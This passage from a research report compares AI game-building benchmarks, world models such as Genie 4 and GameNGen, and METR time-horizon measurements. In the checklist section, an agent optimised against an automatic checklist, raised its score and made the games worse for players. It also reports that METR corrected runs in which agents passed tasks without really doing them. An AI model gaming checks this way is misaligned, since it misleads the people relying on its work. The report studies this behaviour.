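Opus 5 had the highest score on all five kinds of task, with 50.4 out of 100 for building from a brief. The most common problems were missing requirements and errors in the game logic. Opus 5 didn't have much competition, though, because OpenAI's entry was GPT-5.6 Luna rather than Sol, and none of the six models was from Google.

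Chen and colleagues also compared their tests with an AI judge that watched videos, using 100 generated games in which people had labelled behaviours as working or not. The tests agreed with these labels 92.6% of the time and the judge 78.4%, giving equal weight to working and broken behaviours. Benchmarks that score a video therefore probably miss a fair number of broken rules.

In *GameSWE* (2026), agents write code that runs inside 12 existing games. The best agent completed 69.0% of the 150 tasks. Most failures occurred where the new code interacted with the host game, and the agents often missed them in their own checks.

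### Why the scores don't form a trend

The best scores in these benchmarks measure very different things.

| Benchmark | Task | What earns points | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-GameGym, Zhang and colleagues | Write a small game without running it | AI judges' scores for code, pictures and video | 45.0 |
| GameDevBench, Chi and colleagues | Change an existing project | Passing fixed tests | 53.8 |
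| *GameCraft-Bench* | Build a complete game | An AI judge's score for recorded play | 41.5 |
| SWE-Game, Chen and colleagues | Build a game from a brief | Mostly fixed tests, with some credit for looks | 50.4 |
| Spec2Game, Cai and colleagues | Write a game from a detailed specification | Mostly following the specification | 77.3 |
| *GameSWE* | Write code for an existing game | Completing the task | 69.0 |

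The first four benchmarks appeared in that order between September 2025 and September 2026. Because the tasks and scoring changed each time, comparing the best scores across benchmarks doesn't show how much models improved. Those scores barely rise across the first four, then jump with Spec2Game.

The same model can also get very different scores on different benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.9 in Spec2Game and 26.9 on the easiest tasks in *AAAWorld*, where the standard is a commercial game. To put such scores on one scale, researchers need results from many models on several of the same tests, which general capability indices use.

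Comparisons within one benchmark are safer, but they can still miss improvement. In V-GameGym, GPT-4.1 scored 42.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months later, scored 45.0. Their screenshot scores were identical, so either GPT-5's games looked no better or the judge didn't detect the difference.

### Ratings by players

For *Cheap Fun*, a master's thesis from the Polytechnic of Turin, Riggio used three models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) to recreate small games without writing any code. Then 27 people played copies of a platform game and a puzzle game, along with the originals, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the originals about 5.1 on average and the copies 3.9. The copies' lowest score was 2.9, for looks.

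None of Riggio's 126 attempts produced an acceptable game from the first prompt. The successful ones took about eight rounds of correction on average. The standard for the players' comparison was also fairly low, since the originals came from game jams, where people make a game in two or three days.

*AAAWorld*, from November 2026, sets a much higher standard. The team chose 1,001 commercial PC games released between 2016 and 2025. Each prompt names one of them and asks for an original 3D browser game that borrows only its core mechanics. The team used 135 of these tasks to compare models and held back the rest for later rounds.

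Players read about the commercial game and watch a video of it, then play the generated game and rate it in steps of five. A rating below 50 means clearly worse than similar games, 50 to 74 means recognisable and playable with clear gaps, and 75 or more means close to the original within the limited scope of the scene. The 63 players didn't know which model had made each game. After the team removed 342 outlying ratings, 11,794 remained for 979 playable games, at least ten per game.

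Reference Attainment averages these ratings twice. If Pᵢ is the average rating of a model's game for task i, the model's RA over n tasks is

RA = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n.

A game that fails the start-up checks has Pᵢ = 0. Each task has equal weight, however many people rated the game.

Eight models attempted 30 Easy tasks. The four with the highest RA went on to 40 Medium tasks, and the best two of those to 50 Hard tasks. A separate set of 15 Challenge tasks served mainly to compare harnesses, and three newer models attempted only these. The table gives results in OpenCode, a harness that works with models from different developers. The column for working games excludes games that failed to start, so each figure is RA divided by the share of games that started.

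| Model | Easy games that started | Easy: RA | Easy: working games only | Medium: RA | Hard: RA | Challenge: RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 of 30 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 42.7 | 41.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 30 of 30 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 30 of 30 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.6 | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 23 of 30 | 29.2 | 38.0 | 35.2 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 27 of 30 | 28.5 | 31.7 | – | – | – |
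| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 of 30 | 26.9 | 27.8 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 of 30 | 24.5 | 29.3 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 21 of 30 | 13.7 | 19.5 | – | – | – |
| Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | – | – | 48.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | – | – | 45.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | – | – | – | 38.2 |

No model reached an average RA of 50 in any group, so even the best games were usually clearly worse than similar commercial ones. An RA in the forties is low, but the scale is very demanding because it compares games made from a single request with commercial games that took teams years to make.

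The tier names are misleading. The team had Gemini 3.7 Flash build all 1,001 games and sorted the tasks by the games' scores on an automatic checklist. That checklist predicts players' ratings poorly, so a Hard task isn't necessarily harder to do well. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a higher RA on Medium than on Easy.

### Two generations compared

People were posting games made with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and by October they were using Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the Easy tasks, RA rose by 11.8 points from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and by 19.8 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

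A gain in RA can come from more games starting or from better working games. Let s be the share of games that start and q the average rating of those that do, so that RA = s × q. The gain from an older model (1) to a newer one (2) is then

s₂q₂ − s₁q₁ = (s₂ − s₁) × q₁ + s₂ × (q₂ − q₁).

The first term is the gain from reliability and the second is the gain from quality. For the Opus models on Easy, the gain from reliability was (1 − 0.767) × 38.0, or 8.9 points, and the gain from quality was 40.9 − 38.0, or 2.9 points.

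| Comparison | Gain in RA | From reliability | From quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, Easy | 11.8 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, Medium | 3.8 | −0.9 | 4.7 |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, both tiers | 7.2 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Easy | 19.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |

On Easy, about three quarters of the Opus gain came from reliability. On Medium, one Opus 5.5 game failed to start, and the whole gain came from quality.

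Opus 5 failed on seven of the 30 Easy tasks and none of the 40 Medium ones. If failure had been equally likely on all 70 tasks, the chance of all seven being Easy would have been about 1 in 600. Something about those tasks or those runs probably caused the failures, and we don't know how often users would have had the same problem. Across both tiers, quality accounts for slightly more than half of the gain.

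The GPT gain is much larger, and nearly all of it comes from higher quality. Players also grade each game out of 25 on each of four aspects. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, visual quality rose from 4.0 to 8.4, playability from 4.8 to 8.6, feedback to the player's actions from 4.9 to 8.9, and stability from 7.1 to 10.6. Visual quality improved the most proportionally, but the games also played much better.

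The GPT comparison may combine a new generation with a move to a more expensive line of models, because OpenAI has also released GPT-6.1 Sol. *Movie2Game-Bench* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on turning films into browser games. Sol scored 55.2 overall at an average cost of $1.13 per game, and Astra scored 55.4 at $3.93. If the two models are also this close on the tasks in *AAAWorld*, the change of line explains little of the gain.

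The Opus gain on Medium could be partly luck. The 95% intervals, which show how much RA might change with a different sample of tasks, overlap at 31.7 to 38.5 for Opus 5 and 35.8 to 41.8 for Opus 5.5. The intervals for the GPT models on Easy, 22.5 to 31.2 and 44.8 to 48.6, don't overlap, so a lucky choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain that gain.

The improvement within GPT-6 is smaller. On the 15 Challenge tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra had an RA of 45.0, compared with 41.9 for GPT-6 Astra, and did better on 11 of them. With so few tasks, their intervals overlap a lot. The newer model also ran at its maximum reasoning setting, which lets it work for longer before answering.

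These figures can't show whether progress is speeding up. Measuring that would require running at least three generations of one developer's models on the same tasks in the same harness.

### Checklists against players

In *AAAWorld*, the players' ratings correlate only weakly (0.174) with the automatic checklist. Disagreement among the players isn't the main reason. The average rating of a game has an estimated reliability of 0.727, where 1 would mean no random error, so a perfect measure of quality would still have a correlation of about √0.727, or 0.85, with the ratings.

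The choice of games isn't the main reason either. Two strong models made just over half of the 979 games, all for the same 15 Challenge tasks, which leaves less variation for a checklist to measure. But the correlation is only 0.192 among the other 472 games.

The checklist is much better at ranking models than at ranking games. When the eight models are ranked by their average scores on Easy, the correlation between the checklist and RA is 0.81. Averaging over 30 games removes a lot of noise, and both scores count a failed game as zero. The checklist still puts the top two models in the wrong order. It gives 86.8 points to Opus 5.5 and 82.0 to GPT-6 Astra, while players preferred Astra's games by almost six points. Machine-scored benchmarks are thus more trustworthy when models are far apart than when they are close.

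One experiment tested the effect of an agent working towards the checklist over repeated revisions. GPT-6 Astra built a game for each of the 15 Challenge tasks in two harnesses, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex. It then revised each game three times under each of four kinds of guidance, starting from the same 30 games for each kind. The table shows the changes averaged over the two harnesses.

| Guidance for the revisions | Change in checklist score | Change in RA |
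|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions to extend, test and polish the game | +2.3 | −0.3 |
| Automatic checklist reports | +4.0 | −3.4 |
| Short notes from experienced developers | +2.5 | +3.2 |
| Players' scores and comments | +2.9 | +5.1 |

The automatic reports produced the largest gain on the checklist but also the only clear drop in players' ratings. At the start, 22 of the 30 games had a typical playability grade of B or better, on a scale from S down to D. After three rounds of automatic reports, only 9 of those 22 still did. The agent fixed items on the checklist but damaged the games in ways the checklist didn't cover. The same thing could happen in training, which also favours goals that software can check.

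In one racing game, the left and right keys were reversed, and the agent corrected them after feedback from players. The checklist includes whether the keys respond and whether they have different effects, but a car with reversed steering can pass both checks.

Some of the people who rated the final games had also supplied the feedback, and they may have given higher ratings because they were pleased to see their suggestions used. They gave 159 of the 420 final ratings in the group with player feedback. Excluding these raters reduces player feedback's lead over automatic reports from 8.9 to 3.7 points in Codex and from 7.9 to 5.0 in OpenCode.

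### How much the harness matters

Xie and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of harnesses. They had 14 models turn the same eight films into games in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek's harness. AI models then played and scored the games. For a typical model, the best and worst harness were about 7 points apart on a 100-point scale. The gap was 2.8 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 24.2 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Some of each gap is probably due to chance, because the difference between the highest and lowest of three noisy averages tends to exaggerate the real difference.

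Switching harness can change which model scores higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 51.3 to 44.7 in DeepSeek's harness but lost 39.7 to 45.4 in Codex. A model doesn't always score highest in its own developer's harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 55.5 in OpenAI's Codex.

The choice of harness can change a model's score enough to hide the gain from a new model generation or be mistaken for one. On the Challenge tasks in *AAAWorld*, Opus 5.5's RA varied by 6.2 points across five harnesses. On the Medium tasks, its RA was 3.8 points higher than Opus 5's.

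The harness matters partly because it affects reliability. GPT-6 Astra had its lowest RA, 32.0, in a harness where 2 of the 15 games failed to start. The other 13 averaged 36.9, so the failures account for about half of the gap between this harness and the model's best one.

### GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5

Players in *AAAWorld* preferred GPT-6 Astra's games to Opus 5.5's by an average of 5.5 points on the 120 Easy, Medium and Hard tasks. On the 15 Challenge tasks, they preferred Opus 5.5's games in all five harnesses, by 4.9 points in OpenCode. Willison thought Opus 5.5's games were more fun, which agrees with the players' preference on the Challenge tasks but not on the other 120.

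Astra's lead on the larger set is less certain than it looks. To adjust for some players giving higher marks than others, the team also calculated the results using each game's median rating instead of its average. Astra then led by 3.0 points on Easy, 7.0 on Medium and 2.0 on Hard, and only the Medium lead was statistically clear. The Challenge result is also uncertain. Opus 5.5 won 11 of the 15 tasks in OpenCode, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

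The AI players used by Xie and colleagues also gave Astra a higher average score over 22 films, 59.0 compared with 49.8 for Opus 5.5. Astra's overall score was also higher in all three harnesses, but Opus 5.5 did better at bringing the film's content into the game, by 33.4 to 26.9. AI players are an imperfect substitute for people. When ten people played 100 of the games, the AI players' scores were on average 11.1 points higher than the human scores and had a rank correlation of 0.60 with them.

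The two models have different strengths, which may explain part of the disagreement. Astra's games looked better than Opus 5.5's on the Easy, Medium and Hard tasks. But Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead on playability on the Hard tasks, and its lead on the Challenge tasks came mainly from playability and feedback to the player's actions. Someone who cares most about how a game plays could reasonably prefer Opus 5.5, at least for some kinds of game.

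The short play sessions in *AAAWorld* probably favour Astra's strengths, because players notice good graphics at once. Willison spent much longer with his games.

*AAAWorld* also covers only 3D browser games in Three.js, and each model normally built each game once. Its results may not apply to games made in Godot or Unity, or to games developed over several weeks.

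## Systems that generate a playable world as video

All the games covered so far are programs. World models, which generate the pictures directly, have improved quickly since 2024, but their developers mostly report resolution, frame rate and how long a scene stays consistent. Those figures are hard to compare with players' ratings of games written as code.

### How a world model works

Google DeepMind's Genie 2 uses a typical method. According to *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024), it works as follows:

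1. An encoder compresses the starting picture into a small grid of numbers.
2. The player presses a key or moves the mouse.
3. A large neural network takes the compressed frames so far, together with the player's action, and predicts the next compressed frame.
4. A decoder turns this prediction into a full picture for the screen.
5. The new frame joins the history, and the process returns to step 2.

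The network in step 3 is a diffusion model, the kind that many image generators use. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over several passes until a clear picture remains. Every pass takes time, so developers often train a faster version that needs only a few.

These systems learn how a world behaves from recordings. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes how GameNGen was built. The researchers first trained an AI agent to play the 1993 shooter *DOOM* and recorded its sessions. They then trained a diffusion model to predict each frame from the earlier frames and actions. They didn't program in the rule that a shot uses up ammunition, so the model could learn this only from many recorded examples.

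### Why errors build up

GameNGen's predictions of a single frame were quite accurate. They scored 29.4 decibels for peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two pictures match, which is about as good as a compressed JPEG. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, the typical error is

255 / 10^(29.4/20) ≈ 8.6,

or about 3% of the range. But GameNGen runs at 20 frames a second, so it makes 1,200 predictions a minute, and each one starts from frames that already contain errors.

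A simplified calculation shows what can happen next. Let eₜ be the error in frame t. Suppose the model multiplies this error by a when it draws the next frame, and adds a new error ε:

eₜ₊₁ = a × eₜ + ε.

If a is 0.9, the error levels off at ε / (1 − 0.9), or 10ε. If a is 1, the error reaches 1,440ε after a minute at 24 frames a second. If a is greater than 1, the error grows exponentially and the picture soon degrades badly. A model that tends to repair small flaws can therefore keep a usable picture for much longer than one that copies them, even if both are equally accurate on a single frame.

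Training a model only on real past frames doesn't teach it to correct errors. *AlayaWorld* (2026) tried to solve this by deliberately damaging the past frames during training and adding errors collected from the model's own generated sequences. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) surveys other approaches, including reconstructing the scene in 3D and giving the model a separate memory.

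### What lies behind the player

In a game written in code, a tree behind the player is stored as an entry in a list, with its coordinates, until the program removes it. In most world models, the tree exists only in earlier frames. If the player turns around, the model has to redraw the tree from those frames or generate something plausible in its place.

Generating a playable world as video takes a lot of computation. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that when a player returns to a place after a minute, the model must use information from a minute earlier, and it must do so several times a second as new key presses arrive. At 24 frames a second, a minute of history is 1,440 frames.

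*ReWorld* (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus and Alibaba, describes a conflict between control and memory. A system needs only recent frames to respond to the player, but it may need any earlier frame to redraw a place seen before. Keeping every frame eventually exhausts the computer's memory, while keeping only the latest ones loses views the player may return to. ReWorld instead keeps a fixed-size store. In a test where the camera travelled out and back for 64 seconds, it could still regenerate the starting view.

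Suitable training data is also scarce. *Sekai2* (2026) notes that real-world videos seldom return to the same viewpoint, so models get few examples of a place looking the same on a second visit. ReWorld's developers added recordings in which the camera retraces its path.

*Memory Tax* (2026) compared several memory designs and found that retrieving old frames and feeding them back to the model kept scenes very consistent. More elaborate designs, which store the past in a compressed internal form, did not reliably do better.

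### From *DOOM* to Genie 4

The table gives the main published figures. A dash means no comparable figure is available. A 720p picture is normally 1,280 by 720 pixels, and a 360p picture has a quarter as many.

| System | Date | Resolution | Frames per second | How long play stays consistent | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | – | About 1 | Memory of 16 frames | An image |
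| GameNGen | August 2024 | – | 20 | Several minutes | *DOOM* only |
| Oasis | 2024 | – | 20 | Can break down after a few minutes | *Minecraft* only |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | – | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds | An image |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | 24 | A few minutes | Text |
| ReWorld | August 2026 | 1,280 × 704 | – | 64 seconds in the out-and-back test | – |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 720p | 24 | Up to two minutes | Text, an image or both |

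The early systems were either general or fast. The first *Genie* (2024) could generate many kinds of 2D world, but at about one frame a second they weren't really playable. GameNGen was fast enough to play, but it could only imitate an existing game.

Oasis, from the companies Decart and Etched, was trained on millions of hours of *Minecraft* footage and had the same limitation as GameNGen. Kowatek's *Google’s Genie 2 “world model” reveal leaves more questions than answers* reports that Oasis struggled with realistic starting scenes, which had to be simplified into *Minecraft* blocks to work well. Microsoft used its Muse models, which grew out of its World and Human Action Model (WHAM), to make a playable demonstration in the style of *Quake II*. PC Gamer called the demonstration a mess and Genie 3 a marked improvement on it.

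Genie 2 could generate many kinds of 3D world, but it needed a picture to start from. Beebom's *Google’s New Genie 3 AI Lets You Create Interactive Worlds* gives Genie 2's resolution as 360p. DeepMind's published videos of Genie 2 came from a slow version of the model, and the playable real-time version looked worse. Genie 3 was the first in the series to run in real time at full quality, and it needed only a text prompt to start. The improvement for players was therefore probably larger than it looks in the two models' videos.

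Google first gave Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators, and later offered it to subscribers in an app called Project Genie. Google limited sessions in the app to 60 seconds until November 2026, when it raised the limit to three minutes (overfeed.news, *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026).

Google announced Genie 4 in late October 2026 and opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November and to developers a day later. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the system as Google's first real-time world model with sound, including dialogue between characters. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a complicated request into smaller events, tracks the scene as it develops and adjusts the plan if the player changes something.

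The most detailed technical figures come from 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Google's documentation. On a fast connection, Genie 4 responds to a key press after about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds (5 to 12 frames). That may be fine for exploring a landscape but is slow for a shooting game. Developers get at most 120 seconds per session, and Google says scenes and objects stay most consistent in the first 45 to 90 seconds.

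### Has progress slowed?

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the frame rate of the Genie series rose from about one frame a second to 24. Resolution rose from 360p to 720p, four times as many pixels, in the last eight months of that period. Neither frame rate nor resolution changed in the 14 months from Genie 3 to Genie 4.

This doesn't show that the technology stopped improving, because resolution and frame rate also depend on what the developer is willing to pay for. Genie 4 uses 240 tokens per frame, and if that number stayed the same, 60 frames a second would cost 2.5 times as much as 24. Google also added sound and more realistic movement, which may matter more to a player but aren't in the table.

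The length of consistent play should be a better measure, but Google's figures for it are hard to reconcile. In 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. Gangwar reports that Genie 4's two minutes are double Genie 3's limit, which would make that limit one minute. The comparison may refer to Genie 3's visual memory or to the 60-second sessions in the app. Session limits are also a poor guide to consistency, because Google sets them and may take cost into account. Subscribers can now explore a Genie 3 world for three minutes, while developers get two with Genie 4, but this doesn't necessarily mean the older model is more stable.

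The evidence for rapid progress up to August 2025 is strong, since a system that was too slow to play became one that anyone with access could steer in real time. The published figures for the following year are too inconsistent to calculate a rate of improvement.

### Selected videos and independent tests

Developers choose which videos to publish, as they do with demonstrations of written games. Most of the published Genie 2 examples last 10 to 20 seconds, which gives a player little time to walk away from something and come back. DeepMind did include some failures. In one, a ghost appeared in a garden while the player did nothing.

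*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that Google's demonstrations don't settle whether the system maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what should appear next. It gives the example of a player who turns a corner in a castle and returns to find an extra tower. A video can look convincing in either case, so the way to find out is to let a player try to expose inconsistencies, for example by dropping an object, leaving the room and coming back much later.

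Valevski and colleagues showed people short clips of *DOOM* and of GameNGen's imitation. The viewers were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart, even when the model had already been running for five minutes. This is good evidence that the pictures did not visibly decay. But the viewers weren't playing, and a short clip can't show whether an enemy that died two minutes earlier has come back to life.

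Compared with six other recent systems, ReWorld had the most accurate camera control, but its rotation error was still 11.95°. Its developers ran the test themselves, so the result needs independent confirmation. A game written in code has no rotation error, because the program turns the camera by exactly the amount specified.

Benchmarks may provide more independent evidence. Researchers released at least eight for world models in 2026. *StrideWorld* (2026) tests whether scenes stay rigid and actions have consistent effects, while *SceneMemBench* (2026) tests memory of scenes. MIND tests memory and control, and WorldRoamBench tests stability over long periods. The focus on memory and stability suggests that researchers see these as the main weaknesses. None of the figures in the table above comes from a blind test with players like the one in *AAAWorld*, so we don't know how people would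 rate Genie 4's worlds as games.

### Generated video compared with written code

Written code is still the better choice for most games. The table compares a game written as code with a world generated by Genie 4.

| | Written game | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Code that applies the same way every time | Learned patterns that may not hold |
| Score | A stored number | Part of the picture |
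| Saving | The program can write its stored values to a file | Nobody can resume a session after it ends |
| Editing | Slower, but the change is permanent | A typed request takes effect in 1 to 2 seconds, for that session only |
| Cost of play | Almost nothing on the player's own device | About $6.05 a minute |

Keeping score is hard for a world model. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3 often produced legible text only when the description of the world included that text. A score changes during play, so the player can't include it in the description beforehand. Even if the digits are readable, the model has to infer the new total from earlier frames.

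Systems that generate video have similar trouble with rules. Genie 3's developers also listed its narrow range of actions and the interaction of several independent characters as unsolved problems. Many action games need a wide range of actions and several characters that interact. A coding agent can also get a rule wrong, as in the game where the bird flew through pipes, but someone can find the faulty line and fix it permanently.

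GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's raccoon game cost $23.28 to build, which would pay for less than four minutes of Genie 4. If 1,000 people each played for ten minutes, generating their worlds with Genie 4 would cost about $60,500, while the raccoon game would still cost $23.28 plus a little for hosting.

This gap comes from the number of tokens video uses, not from a high price per token. Genie 4's video costs $17.50 per million tokens, only slightly more than the $15 that Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists for text from Gemini 4 Neon. But a minute of Genie 4 uses 345,600 tokens, more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra wrote for the entire raccoon game, and every further minute uses the same number. The price would have to fall enormously before generated video could compete with code on running cost.

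World models can produce realistic scenery, movement and sound without anyone building the objects, and a player can start a storm by typing a sentence. Google suggests using Genie 4 to try out ideas for interactive experiences, visualise spaces, and train robots and AI agents. These uses don't always need a score or a saved game, and two minutes may be enough for some.

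## Time horizons: how long a task a model can finish

The game benchmarks and the published figures for world models don't show how fast models are improving, because their tasks and measures keep changing. METR, a nonprofit research group, tries to solve this by measuring how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a language model can finish. This unit isn't tied to any one benchmark. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are closer to writing a game's code than to designing it or making its art.

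### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take between one minute and about 30 hours, and seven were machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Software scores every task.

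The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An agent attempts the same task several times (six in the current version), generally with the same instructions and tools.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

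The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours. It gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people have about five years of relevant experience on average. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run. Its staff also look for runs in which the agent got a passing score without really doing the task, and correct those scores.

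Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out the curve. If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task becomes twice as long. METR chooses the α and β that best match each model's successes and failures. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 to 1 and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

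t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

METR calculates the horizons without using the models' release dates, which it adds only afterwards to plot the horizons on a chart. The method therefore doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

### A worked example

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes when OpenAI released the model in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two points are enough to draw the model's whole curve of success rate against task length.

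At 80%, the log-odds are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386, and at 50% they are zero. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes log₂(137 / 25) = 2.454 doublings, so

β = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565.

An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, which is log₂(480 / 137) = 1.809 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The log-odds there are −0.565 × 1.809 = −1.022, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.022) ≈ 0.26.

GPT-5 had about a 26% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. The same curve gives 86% for a 15-minute task, 66% for one hour and 9% for 40 hours. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden cutoff.

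These percentages are averages over many tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only some of the failures.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would matter more to someone who needs dependable results. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the estimate.

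### What the horizon doesn't measure

A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it would take a person, not by how long the model runs. Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours improving *Battle Drones*, but its horizon can't be inferred from that, since a model can spend all night on something a person would finish in an hour. In METR's tests, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write the code in one go.

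A long task also has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, building twelve similar stages for a fighting game isn't a task twelve times as long as building one. Debugging a complicated system is a better example of a long task, because each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

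The human times are for people new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A two-hour job on METR's scale might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, so a model with a two-hour horizon is much less useful to an experienced developer than a reader might expect from the number.

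### Estimates from 2025 and early 2026

In March 2025, the best model Kwa and colleagues tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could cheat. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models on the new set.

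The table shows how many days the horizon took to double, depending on which tasks METR used and which year the trend starts.

| Start of the trend | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on the newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR couldn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the newer tasks, so the 2019 figure in the third column reuses the old estimates for those models. The starting year affects these figures more than the choice of tasks does. People who quote seven months for 2025 and about four months for 2026 are partly comparing a trend that starts in 2019 with one that starts in 2023.

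The later start dates also leave fewer models to fit, so the result is less certain. Even so, growth is faster in the more recent periods for both sets of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics.

METR soon ran short of difficult tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which could mean anything from hardly any progress since Opus 4.5 to more than a twelvefold jump.

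The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks. To find the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that the model sometimes fails. When most of those are very long, a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The November 2026 report

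*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's attempt to deal with this. METR added tasks that would take people much longer than those in the earlier set, and open-ended tasks that software can't easily score. It looked at public models, focusing on skills that matter for AI research and development.

On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

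The result is less precise than it sounds, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) mentions this limitation but also describes the models as able to finish about a working week of tasks. That description is generous, because 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour days and the models have only a 50% chance of success at that length.

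Models' results on the judgement tasks were much less impressive. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

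Models show signs of improvement on the design task. Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than the standard METR sets for its own research, since METR still didn't want to use the results. Grades like these can't give a doubling time, because there are few judgement tasks and nobody knows how many hours of human work separate one grade from the next.

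The games in *AAAWorld* showed a similar gap between checklist scores and players' ratings. A model has to anticipate what other people will value, whether it is designing an evaluation for researchers to use or a game for people to play. METR's horizon is therefore a better guide to how quickly models are learning to build working games than to how quickly the games are becoming fun.

### Joining results from different sets of tasks

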